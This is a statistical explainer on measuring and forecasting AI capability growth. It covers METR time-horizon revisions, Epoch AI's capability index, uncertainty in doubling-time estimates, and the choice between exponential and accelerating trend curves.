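METR had already revised its test in January 2026, when it replaced Time Horizon 1.0. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

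METR then estimated 14 models' horizons again. It left out models that were no longer available, models that were too old for its software, and models that had been far behind the frontier. The changes followed a pattern:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
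| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The oldest models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose, so the trend line became steeper. The models at the top and bottom of the table were released 32 months apart. Their horizons are 5.7 doublings apart on the old version of the test and 6.5 on the new one, which shortens the doubling time between them from 5.6 to 4.9 months.

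For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. That means about 26% more doublings per year (2.8 instead of 2.2), although METR describes it as 20% faster progress, which is roughly the reduction in the doubling time. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days. These changes came mostly from the new selection of tasks, since METR found that its new testing software had only a small effect.

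The trend since 2019 hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions that this is limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old version. METR believes that the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it is now measuring a slightly different quantity. It considers the new version better, but it had no fixed rule for selecting tasks that would have kept the two versions comparable.

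### Connecting two versions of a test

Researchers can connect two versions of a test by running the same models on both, which is called linking. The simplest link is a constant factor, such as 1.3, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. But the new version might also stretch the scale, widening the gap between weak and strong models.

Costa tested for this with seven systems that had horizons on both versions. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

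log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

A slope b of 1 would mean that results on the two versions differ by a constant factor. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the drop to 131 days.

With only seven systems, the slope is imprecise: its 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which would reduce 165 days to between 119 and 162. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single system. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would tend to pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the real stretch could be larger. He presents the calculation as a diagnostic, not a formula for converting old horizons into new ones.

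Costa also calculated the power of the comparison, which is the probability that it would detect a real departure from a slope of 1. With seven systems, the power reaches 80% only if the slope differs from 1 by about 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 31 shared systems, assuming the same scatter and the same range of horizons. Even a difference of 0.10 would change a doubling time of 131 days by about two weeks.

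The number of shared systems needed also depends on which ones researchers choose. Five of the seven models in METR's table have new horizons between one hour and five and a half hours, so the two versions of GPT-4 are the only evidence about the lower part of the scale. Models spread evenly across the range would give a more precise slope. Costa recommends choosing shared systems from across the old range of scores and from different model families.

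### What changed in November 2026

The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 has longer tasks than the earlier versions and adds tasks other than the program-checked kind they used. In one new task, models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

A wider selection of tasks should give a better picture of what models can do, but it makes the long-term trend harder to interpret. Suppose horizons double every four months on checkable tasks and every eight months on tasks that call for judgment (invented figures). A suite that mixes the two would show a doubling time in between, depending on how many tasks of each kind it contained. If a later version had more judgment tasks, progress would seem to slow even if the doubling time for each group had stayed the same. Separate trends for the two groups would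 avoid this. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

Longer tasks are also more expensive to time. If METR has to rely on expert guesses, which were less accurate than timings in its earlier suite, the errors will again be largest for the strongest models. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian suggested checking for such problems by publishing horizons with a plot of how difficult tasks are for AI systems against how long they take people. If difficulty stops rising with human time over some range, as they found between 2 and 30 minutes, a longer horizon in that range means little.

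### Putting many tests on one scale

METR can express its results in hours because it has a human completion time for every task. Most benchmarks don't have these times. The ECI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the scores alone. This is similar to item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* derives the formula from a simple assumption. A model's score on a benchmark should rise roughly in proportion to its capability, except that it stays near 0% while the benchmark is much too hard and near 100% once it is much too easy. A smooth curve with these properties is S-shaped:

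score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark with questions of very similar difficulty has a high slope, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Solving the formula for C gives

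C = D + logit(score) / α.

Suppose Model A has taken only Test 1, Model C only Test 2, and Model B both. Test 1 has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and Test 2 has a slope of 2, which is known from other models' results.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Model C | – | 50% | 3 |

Model A scores 50% on Test 1, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. Model B scores 88% on Test 1, and the logit of 88% is 2, so its capability is 2. On Test 2, Model B scores 12%, whose logit is −2. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts Model B 1 unit below the test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C scores 50% on Test 2, so its capability is also 3. Models A and C have no test in common, yet the formula places them 3 units apart and predicts that Model C would score 95% on Test 1.

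The comparison between A and C depends entirely on Model B. If B had scored 5% on Test 2 instead of 12%, the gap between A and C would be about 3.5 units. The same 7-point drop from 50% to 43% would have changed the gap by only 0.14 units. A shared model is therefore most useful when neither test is much too easy or much too hard for it. The gap also depends on Test 2's slope, and would be 4 units if that slope were 1. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so a reliable link needs several.

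Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they provide few links between benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

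### What the common scale assumes

The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. To fix the scale, Epoch AI gives one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. The published ECI converts these values to larger numbers. Its zero is also arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

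Epoch AI makes the capability units easier to interpret by comparing them with METR's time horizons. A straight line relates capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to this line, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies horizons by 7.6 each year, so they double about every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives around 5 months, but its formula gives the shorter figure.

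The formula also assumes a particular S-shaped curve, and a different curve would change which improvements count as equal. Costa shows how much this choice can matter, using six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With raw percentages, the slope between the tests was 1.31, so MMLU-Pro seemed to widen the differences between models. With logits, which the ECI's formula uses, the slope was 0.98, close to the slope of 1 that a constant shift would produce. With logarithms of the percentages, it was 1.98.

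Logits suit scores that run from 0% to 100%, but six systems are too few to show that logits are correct. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 systems. The two tests also differ in more than difficulty. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options, and it requires more reasoning, so a model could improve on one test without improving equally on the other.

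The ECI's most obvious simplification is that it describes each model with a single number. The formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 available scores, where the average R² is 0.81. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

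Such differences affect the trend if the mix of benchmarks changes. If programming improves faster than other skills and new programming tests make up a growing share of the data, the ECI will rise faster without any change in the models. Splitting a benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

New benchmarks cause a further problem, because at first almost every model does badly on them. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 2% on a new test. The formula gives the test a difficulty of 3.9 if its slope is 2, but only 3.0 if its slope is 4. At 0.55 units a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress, and a handful of scores near zero give little indication of which slope is right. Epoch AI thinks it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.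 The estimates improve once stronger models score near the middle of the test's range. Because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, those later scores can also change the estimated capabilities of models released years earlier.

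## How precisely can a growth rate be estimated from a few releases?

Even on a perfect scale, a dozen releases would give only a rough growth rate. Some models land above the trend and others below it, so a line through a few of them partly reflects luck. The standard formula for the resulting error assumes that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the last. That assumption is doubtful for AI, and without it the estimates become much less precise.

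### The standard error of a slope

The standard error of a fitted slope is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one:

standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

Here σ is the scatter, the typical distance, in doublings, between a model and the trend line. The release dates t are in years, and t̄ is their average. Every release adds to the sum under the root, and releases far from the average date add the most. The error is therefore smaller when there is less scatter, more releases or a longer record.

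Suppose the true rate is three doublings a year, or one every four months, and the scatter is half a doubling. That much scatter is realistic from measurement error alone, since METR's 95% intervals for individual models have historically reached about a factor of 2, or one doubling, in each direction.

With 12 releases spaced evenly over two years, the sum is 4.73 and its square root is 2.17. The standard error is 0.5 / 2.17 = 0.23 doublings a year. For a 95% range, we multiply this by 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96 because we also estimate σ from the same 12 points. The result is 3 ± 0.51 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3.4 to 4.8 months. With six releases over one year, the standard error is 0.60, the multiplier rises to 2.78, and the 95% range for the doubling time is 2.6 to 9 months.

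| Releases | Period | Standard error (doublings a year) | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 0.23 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| 6 | 2 years | 0.30 | 3.1 to 5.5 months |
| 12 | 1 year | 0.46 | 3.0 to 6.1 months |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.60 | 2.6 to 9 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 1.34 | 1.4 months to no growth at all |

Six releases over two years give a better estimate than 12 over one year, because doubling the period quadruples the sum under the root, while doubling the number of releases less than doubles it. The ranges for doubling time are also lopsided. Doubling time is one divided by the rate, so a rate near zero gives an extremely long doubling time.

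Rates for single years therefore need wide margins of error. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimates the doubling time of METR's horizons at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, or 2.7 and 2.0 doublings a year. If each rate came from six releases like those in the example, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.85, so a gap of 0.7 could easily be due to chance.

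### The first and last models count most

A fitted line remains valid when release dates are uneven, because the formula uses the actual dates. Calculating a growth rate between each model and the next, then averaging those rates, is unreliable when the dates are uneven. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) lists re-estimated horizons for 18 models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out one day apart in November 2025, with horizons of 2.0 and 1.9 hours, a rate of minus 27 doublings a year. Claude Opus 4.5 followed five days later with a horizon of 3.7 hours, a rate of plus 70 doublings a year.

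A straight line through the logarithms of all 18 horizons gives a sensible doubling time of 130 days. But a few models determine most of it, as their shares of the sum under the root show:

| Released | Models | Share of Σ(t − t̄)² |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 29% |
| November 2023 | 1 | 12% |
| March to June 2024 | 4 | 16% |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | 6 | 4% |
| August 2025 | 2 | 7% |
| November and December 2025 | 4 | 32% |

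If the horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, were half as long, the estimated doubling time would fall from 130 to 123 days. Halving the horizon of o1, from December 2024, would change the estimate by less than a day. Leaving out GPT-4 would shorten the estimated doubling time to 114 days.

The scatter around this line is about one doubling, twice the figure in the worked example, and the 95% range for the doubling time is 106 to 167 days. Some of the scatter comes from the curve Gulyas used to estimate the horizons, which assumes only that longer tasks are never easier. With METR's logistic curve, the scatter for the same 18 models is about 0.75 doublings, and the doubling time is 121 days, with a range of 104 to 144.

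### When one model's luck carries over to the next

These ranges treat each model's distance from the trend as independent of the others'. But when a company finds a better training method, its later models use the method too and competitors copy it, so the whole frontier stays higher than it would have been.

A random walk with drift describes this kind of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

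yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the average change per period (the drift), and n is a random shock. Each value starts from the previous one, so shocks accumulate. Under the straight-line model, by contrast, a lucky year leaves no trace in the next.

The natural estimate of the drift is the average of all the changes. When we add up the changes, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

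estimated rate = (last value − first value) / time between them.

With irregular dates, the best estimate of the growth rate is still the total gain divided by the total time, provided that the variance of the shocks is proportional to the length of each gap. Releases between the first and last therefore do not improve this estimate and are useful only for estimating the size of the shocks.

If the shocks in one year have a standard deviation of s doublings, the rate estimated over T years has a standard error of s / √T. If s = 1 and the true rate is three doublings a year, the rate estimated from a two-year record has a standard error of 0.71 doublings a year, three times as large as in the example with 12 independent errors. The 95% range for the doubling time is then 2.7 to 7.4 months, even if we know s exactly. This range is the same for 12 releases as for 120. Halving the standard error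 requires a record four times as long.

Estimating a growth rate from only two points is risky when the points are noisy. In Gulyas's table, the horizon rises from 3.1 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.2 hours for GPT-5.2, a doubling every 145 days. If the series had ended three weeks earlier with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimated doubling time would have been 189 days. If it had still ended with GPT-5.2 but started with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the estimate would have been 102 days.

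Uncertainty about the oldest models' horizons is a particular problem. METR has argued that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds, because the long-run slope would be similar. This somewhat understates the effect. That sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings, which over seven years changes a growth rate calculated from only the first and last models by 0.37 doublings a year, about a fifth of the long-run rate. A fitted line is less sensitive because it also uses the models in between, but GPT-2 is at the end of the line where an error changes the slope most.

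Real progress probably combines lasting and temporary luck. A new training method has lasting effects, while a lucky set of test tasks affects one model's score. All luck is temporary in the straight-line model and permanent in the random walk, so the two give very different margins of error for the same record.

### How forecast errors grow

The difference matters even more for forecasts. Under a random walk, a forecast goes wrong because new shocks arrive and because the estimated drift was off to begin with. If m is the number of past yearly changes used for the estimate and τ is the number of years ahead, then

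expected squared error = s² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from summing the new shocks, one for each year. The drift estimate has a variance of s²/m, and the forecast multiplies the estimate's error by τ, which produces the τ²/m term. Farmer and Lafond multiply the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when s is estimated from the same data. This raises the expected squared error by half when m is 7, and the formula does not apply when m is 3 or less.

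For the two-year record with three doublings a year, the typical forecast errors are:

| Years ahead | Straight line, σ = 0.5, 12 releases | Random walk, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 doublings | 1.2 doublings |
| 2 | 0.9 doublings | 2.0 doublings |
| 5 | 1.5 doublings | 4.2 doublings |

An error of 4.2 doublings is a factor of about 18. Under these assumptions, anyone who forecasts five years ahead from two years of data should expect to be too high or too low by about that factor, even if the average growth rate doesn't change.

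Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts for independent shocks. This is probably because the shocks were correlated from year to year, so one year of unusually rapid improvement tended to follow another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation and chose the value that best matched the errors. Estimating the parameter directly from the individual series gave a much lower value, which did not match the errors. At the fitted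 value, the standard error of a long-run growth rate is nearly 40% larger than s / √T.

When Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 yearly changes instead of four, their errors fell roughly as expected if each technology's average rate had stayed constant. That favours fitting a technology's whole record rather than only its last few years. But even a long record leaves considerable uncertainty. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year over 33 years of data, yet the method gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

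One reason to expect larger errors for AI is that Farmer and Lafond's results apply to technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over their full histories, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so someone extrapolating an AI trend has to assume that AI will keep improving.

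The other reason is that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, with yearly shocks about three-quarters as large as their yearly improvement. If that held at three doublings a year, s would be about 2.3 doublings, more than twice the value in the table. This is a long extrapolation, because the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, halved in cost only about 1.2 times a year. But it suggests that s = 1 is not especially pessimistic.

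### Errors that all models share

A measurement error can affect one model or all of them. If a model happens to be good at a few of the long tasks in METR's suite, only its horizon is too long, and the error is part of the scatter σ. A uniform error in the human times shifts every horizon equally, so it affects neither the slope nor σ.

METR thinks its human times are too long because the people it timed had much less context for each task than a professional has in a regular job. Correcting for this would shorten the horizons without changing the doubling time, as long as the missing context slowed people down by the same factor on short and long tasks.

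*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes a much larger error of this kind. According to this analysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but correcting them moves forecasts of future milestones by no more than about a year. That is plausible, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 14 months at METR's current rate of one doubling every 131 days.

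A shared error changes the slope if it grows with task length. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. METR would then count 9.9 doublings between those two lengths when there were only 8.9, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 146. METR defends its estimate by noting that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even a sizeable error at one end changes the long-run doubling time only a little.

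This defence is weaker over a short period. If the same error arises entirely between one hour and 16 hours, METR counts four doublings when there were only three, and the true doubling time over that range is 175 days. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised this concern about 2025. Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the year's acceleration look larger or smaller than it was.

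None of these errors can create exponential growth where there is none because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR calculates each horizon from the tasks and results alone, and adds the date only when it draws the chart.

### How much do uncertain human times matter?

METR computes its confidence intervals as if the human time for each task were exact. But it has about four human attempts for a typical task, and it relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. By the estimates in METR (2026), averaging four successful attempts reduces the typical error in a task's length from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.5.

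The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 includes this uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the trend. It allows for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks on which nobody succeeded. The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Because the squares of independent errors add, the human times contribute an error a little over half as large as the one METR already reports.

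Random errors have a modest effect because METR uses many tasks, and times that are too long for some tasks tend to offset times that are too short for others. Systematic errors do not cancel, so when ErnestScribbler tested them, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

At first, the factor of 2.3 affects a forecast more than a 10% error in the growth rate does. It equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date when the frontier reaches a given horizon, such as a 40-hour week, by about five months. A 10% error in the growth rate takes more than four years to add up to 1.2 doublings.

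METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. Suppose the people timed on 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on one-minute tasks. The slower group would need 32 hours for the long tasks, and the true doubling time would be 119 days instead of 131.

There is some reason for concern, because METR reports that the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. Skill therefore varied with the type of work, but whether it also varied with task length is unknown. The bias would at least counteract the likely overestimates among METR's longest tasks, though nobody has measured which is larger.

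Even random errors in task lengths can change the trend's slope slightly, because they mostly affect the newest models. METR's correction for them cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 36%. Applying the same cut to the two strongest of the 18 models that Gulyas lists lengthens the doubling time from 130 to 135 days. That five-day change is small compared with the range of 106 to 167 days that the scatter already implies.

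### Methods designed for irregular dates

A state-space model allows for both temporary and lasting luck. In this model, the true frontier moves as a random walk with drift, and nobody observes it directly. Each measured horizon equals the true value on that date plus a measurement error. Statisticians usually estimate the true value with the Kalman filter, which works through the releases in order and updates the estimate after each one.

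Suppose the current estimate of the frontier is 4 hours, with a variance of 0.25 squared doublings. The drift is three doublings a year and s is 1. Three months later, a company releases a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours and a measurement variance of 0.5.

1. The prediction for the new date is 0.75 doublings higher, at 6.7 hours. A quarter of a year of new shocks raises its variance from 0.25 to 0.5.
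2. The measurement gets a weight equal to the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the two variances: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or one half.
3. The measurement is 1.25 doublings above the prediction, so the estimate rises by half of that, to 10.4 hours. Its variance falls back to 0.25.

The weight depends on the gap between releases. If the new model had come out after two weeks, its measurement would have had a weight of 37%, since the true frontier could hardly have moved so far in that time. After a year, the weight would have been 71%. The method can also give a precise measurement more weight than an imprecise one, which is useful for METR's data because the newest models have by far the widest intervals. And it estimates the frontier on dates when no company released anything, with a margin of error that widens during long gaps.

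The difficulty is that someone has to supply s and σ, and a dozen releases say little about how much of the scatter is lasting. With 12 releases over two years, the gain from one model to the next has a variance of

s² × gap + 2σ²,

because it includes the shocks during the gap and the measurement errors of both models. If σ is 0.5, this comes to 0.50 when s is 0 and 0.68 when s is 1. An estimate of a variance from 11 gains has a standard error of about 45%, or 0.3 in this case, so the data could hardly distinguish between the two. Yet the growth rate has a standard error of 0.23 if s is 0 and at least 0.71 if s is 1. The width of the final interval therefore depends mostly on the analyst's assumption.

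Outside information can help. METR's bootstrap gives an approximate σ for each model, although it includes errors that the models share. The size of the lasting shocks could be estimated from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond similarly used one value across all 53 technologies for the tendency of shocks to come in runs, because the individual series, often only 15 or 20 years long, were too short to estimate it separately.

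A Gaussian process is more flexible about the shape of the trend. The analyst specifies how strongly the trend's values on any two dates are correlated, rather than choosing a formula for the curve. The correlation usually weakens as the dates get further apart. Only the gaps between dates matter, so uneven spacing is not a problem. The method produces a smooth curve between releases, with a reasonable margin of error. The random walk and the straight line are both special cases of a Gaussian process, so adopting the method does not settle the choice between them.

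Beyond the last release, the forecast depends heavily on that choice. With the most common correlation function and a length scale of one year, values one year apart have a correlation of 0.61, which drops to 0.14 after two years and 0.01 after three. If recent models departed from the assumed average trend, that departure therefore has almost no effect on a forecast three years ahead. The forecast returns to the average trend, and if that trend is a straight line, its slope has to be estimated from the same dozen releases.

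## Is growth exponential or faster than exponential?

A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant doubling time. If the doubling time is shrinking, time horizons are growing faster than exponentially, and a straight-line forecast will predict milestones later than they actually occur. Over the few years for which data exist, a gently bending curve looks almost the same as a straight line, so the dispute is mostly about how to choose between curves that fit the past equally well.

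### The candidate curves

If y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and t is the time in years, the doubling time in years is 1 divided by the slope of y against t.

| Curve | Formula | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 1 / b |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 1 / (b + 2ct) |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | 1 / (bp(t + t₀)^(p−1)) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | (t₀ − t)² / b |

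The analyst fits the constants separately for each curve. The doubling time keeps shrinking on the quadratic if c is above 0, and on the power law if p is above 1, but it never reaches zero, so the horizon is finite at every date. On the hyperbola, the doubling time reaches zero at t₀, where the horizon becomes infinite.

The next table gives an invented example with four curves that all start with a doubling time of 4 months. Three of them accelerate, and their growth rates initially rise by one doubling per year every year.

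| Curve | Doubling time after 1 year | Doubling time after 3 years | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Power law (p = 1.5) | 3.1 months | 2.3 months | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Quadratic | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Hyperbola (t₀ = 6) | 2.8 months | 1.0 month | 3.6 | 18.0 |

After one year, the three accelerating curves are within 0.15 doublings of each other, far less than the error in a single measured horizon. After three years, the hyperbola is 23 times as high as the quadratic.

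*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes hyperbolic growth as growth whose percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, and names AI systems that improve AI systems as a possible cause. In exponential growth, a quantity that is twice as large grows twice as fast. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, it grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next take six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. According to the paper, limits usually slow such growth long before then and turn it into an S-curve.

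### Scoring rival curves

A quadratic can always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because it becomes a straight line when c, the coefficient of its squared term, is zero. Even if the true trend is straight, adding the squared term to a line fitted through 12 releases removes 10% of the remaining squared error on average. Analysts therefore either penalise extra parameters or test the curve on data they left out of the fit.

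The two common penalties are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lower value is preferred. With 12 releases, the quadratic has the lower AIC if it reduces the squared error by more than 15%. If the trend were truly straight, this would happen by chance about 23% of the time. For BIC the reduction must exceed 19%, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. For a version of AIC designed for small samples, the figures are 32% and about 7%.

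These error rates assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the previous model's. If deviations carry over from one model to the next, as in a random walk, the record will drift away from a straight line more often, and all three criteria will produce more false positives for a bend in the trend.

A real acceleration is also easy to miss. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 2 to 4 doublings a year over two years, an acceleration of 1 doubling per year, per year, so that the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3. With 12 evenly spaced releases and a scatter of half a doubling, the estimate of this acceleration has a standard error of 0.83. Most analysts with such a record could not rule out a straight line.

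Leave-one-out prediction compares curves without a complexity penalty. The analyst hides one observation, fits the curve to the others, scores its prediction of the hidden one, and repeats this for every observation. This is an easy test for a trend, because the curve usually only has to interpolate between earlier and later releases. The test is easier still when observations are related, as successive models from one company are. METR hid whole families of tasks at once for this reason in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

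The expanding-window test is closer to real forecasting. An analyst fits each curve to the data up to a date such as June 2024, scores its predictions of what came later, then adds the next observation and repeats the process. A curve that bends too sharply because it was fitted to a few models that scored well by chance will predict badly. But the first fits use very few points, and the later forecasts overlap so much that they provide only a handful of independent tests.

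Rival curves also have to be fitted on the same scale for their errors to be comparable. The errors of a hyperbola fitted to time horizons in hours and an exponential fitted to their logarithms don't show which curve is better. Because least-squares fitting squares each error, a 10% error on a four-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much in hours as a 10% error on a four-minute horizon. In logarithms, the two count equally.

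### Four shapes, one record

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) is a Bayesian reanalysis that tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. Moss estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together, so uncertainty in one carried over to the others, whereas METR fits a trend to horizons it has already estimated.

Moss scored the four fits by leave-one-out prediction, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each gave to the hidden observations. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted success rates matched the actual ones almost equally well. Moss concluded that the data could not separate the four. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals, were much further apart:

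| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either. The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model links horizons of about that length to fully automated programming. All the intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

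Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates and narrowed it as far as the data allowed. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about the date. The power law was more informative because it allows growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit came out faster. Among curves of that type, this is some evidence against a slowdown before 2026.

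Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis left out METR's older measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that over the whole period the best fits would be a straight line and a power law that accelerates slightly. After Moss added the older models, the four curves scored within about 3 points of each other, but the combined data had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss prefers to forecast from only the recent data. The choice of data matters about as much as the choice of curve, because fitting one smooth curve across a sudden change of pace can make it look like steady acceleration.

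Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also disputed Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. Moss had argued that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty for their length. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, including unusually hard ones, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument.

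Barry's Bayesian model put the 80% horizons of recent models at about twice METR's figures. He suspects that Moss's figures came out so low because Moss treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement is about the level of the trend, so settling it would not show whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

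The most thorough comparison so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April 2026. It covers four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1;
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, from school competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath;
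- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here roughly from the slowest growth to the fastest:

| Curve | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and for all others |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break if BIC favours the break |
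| Log-augmented line, y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential, y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | An infinite value at a finite date |

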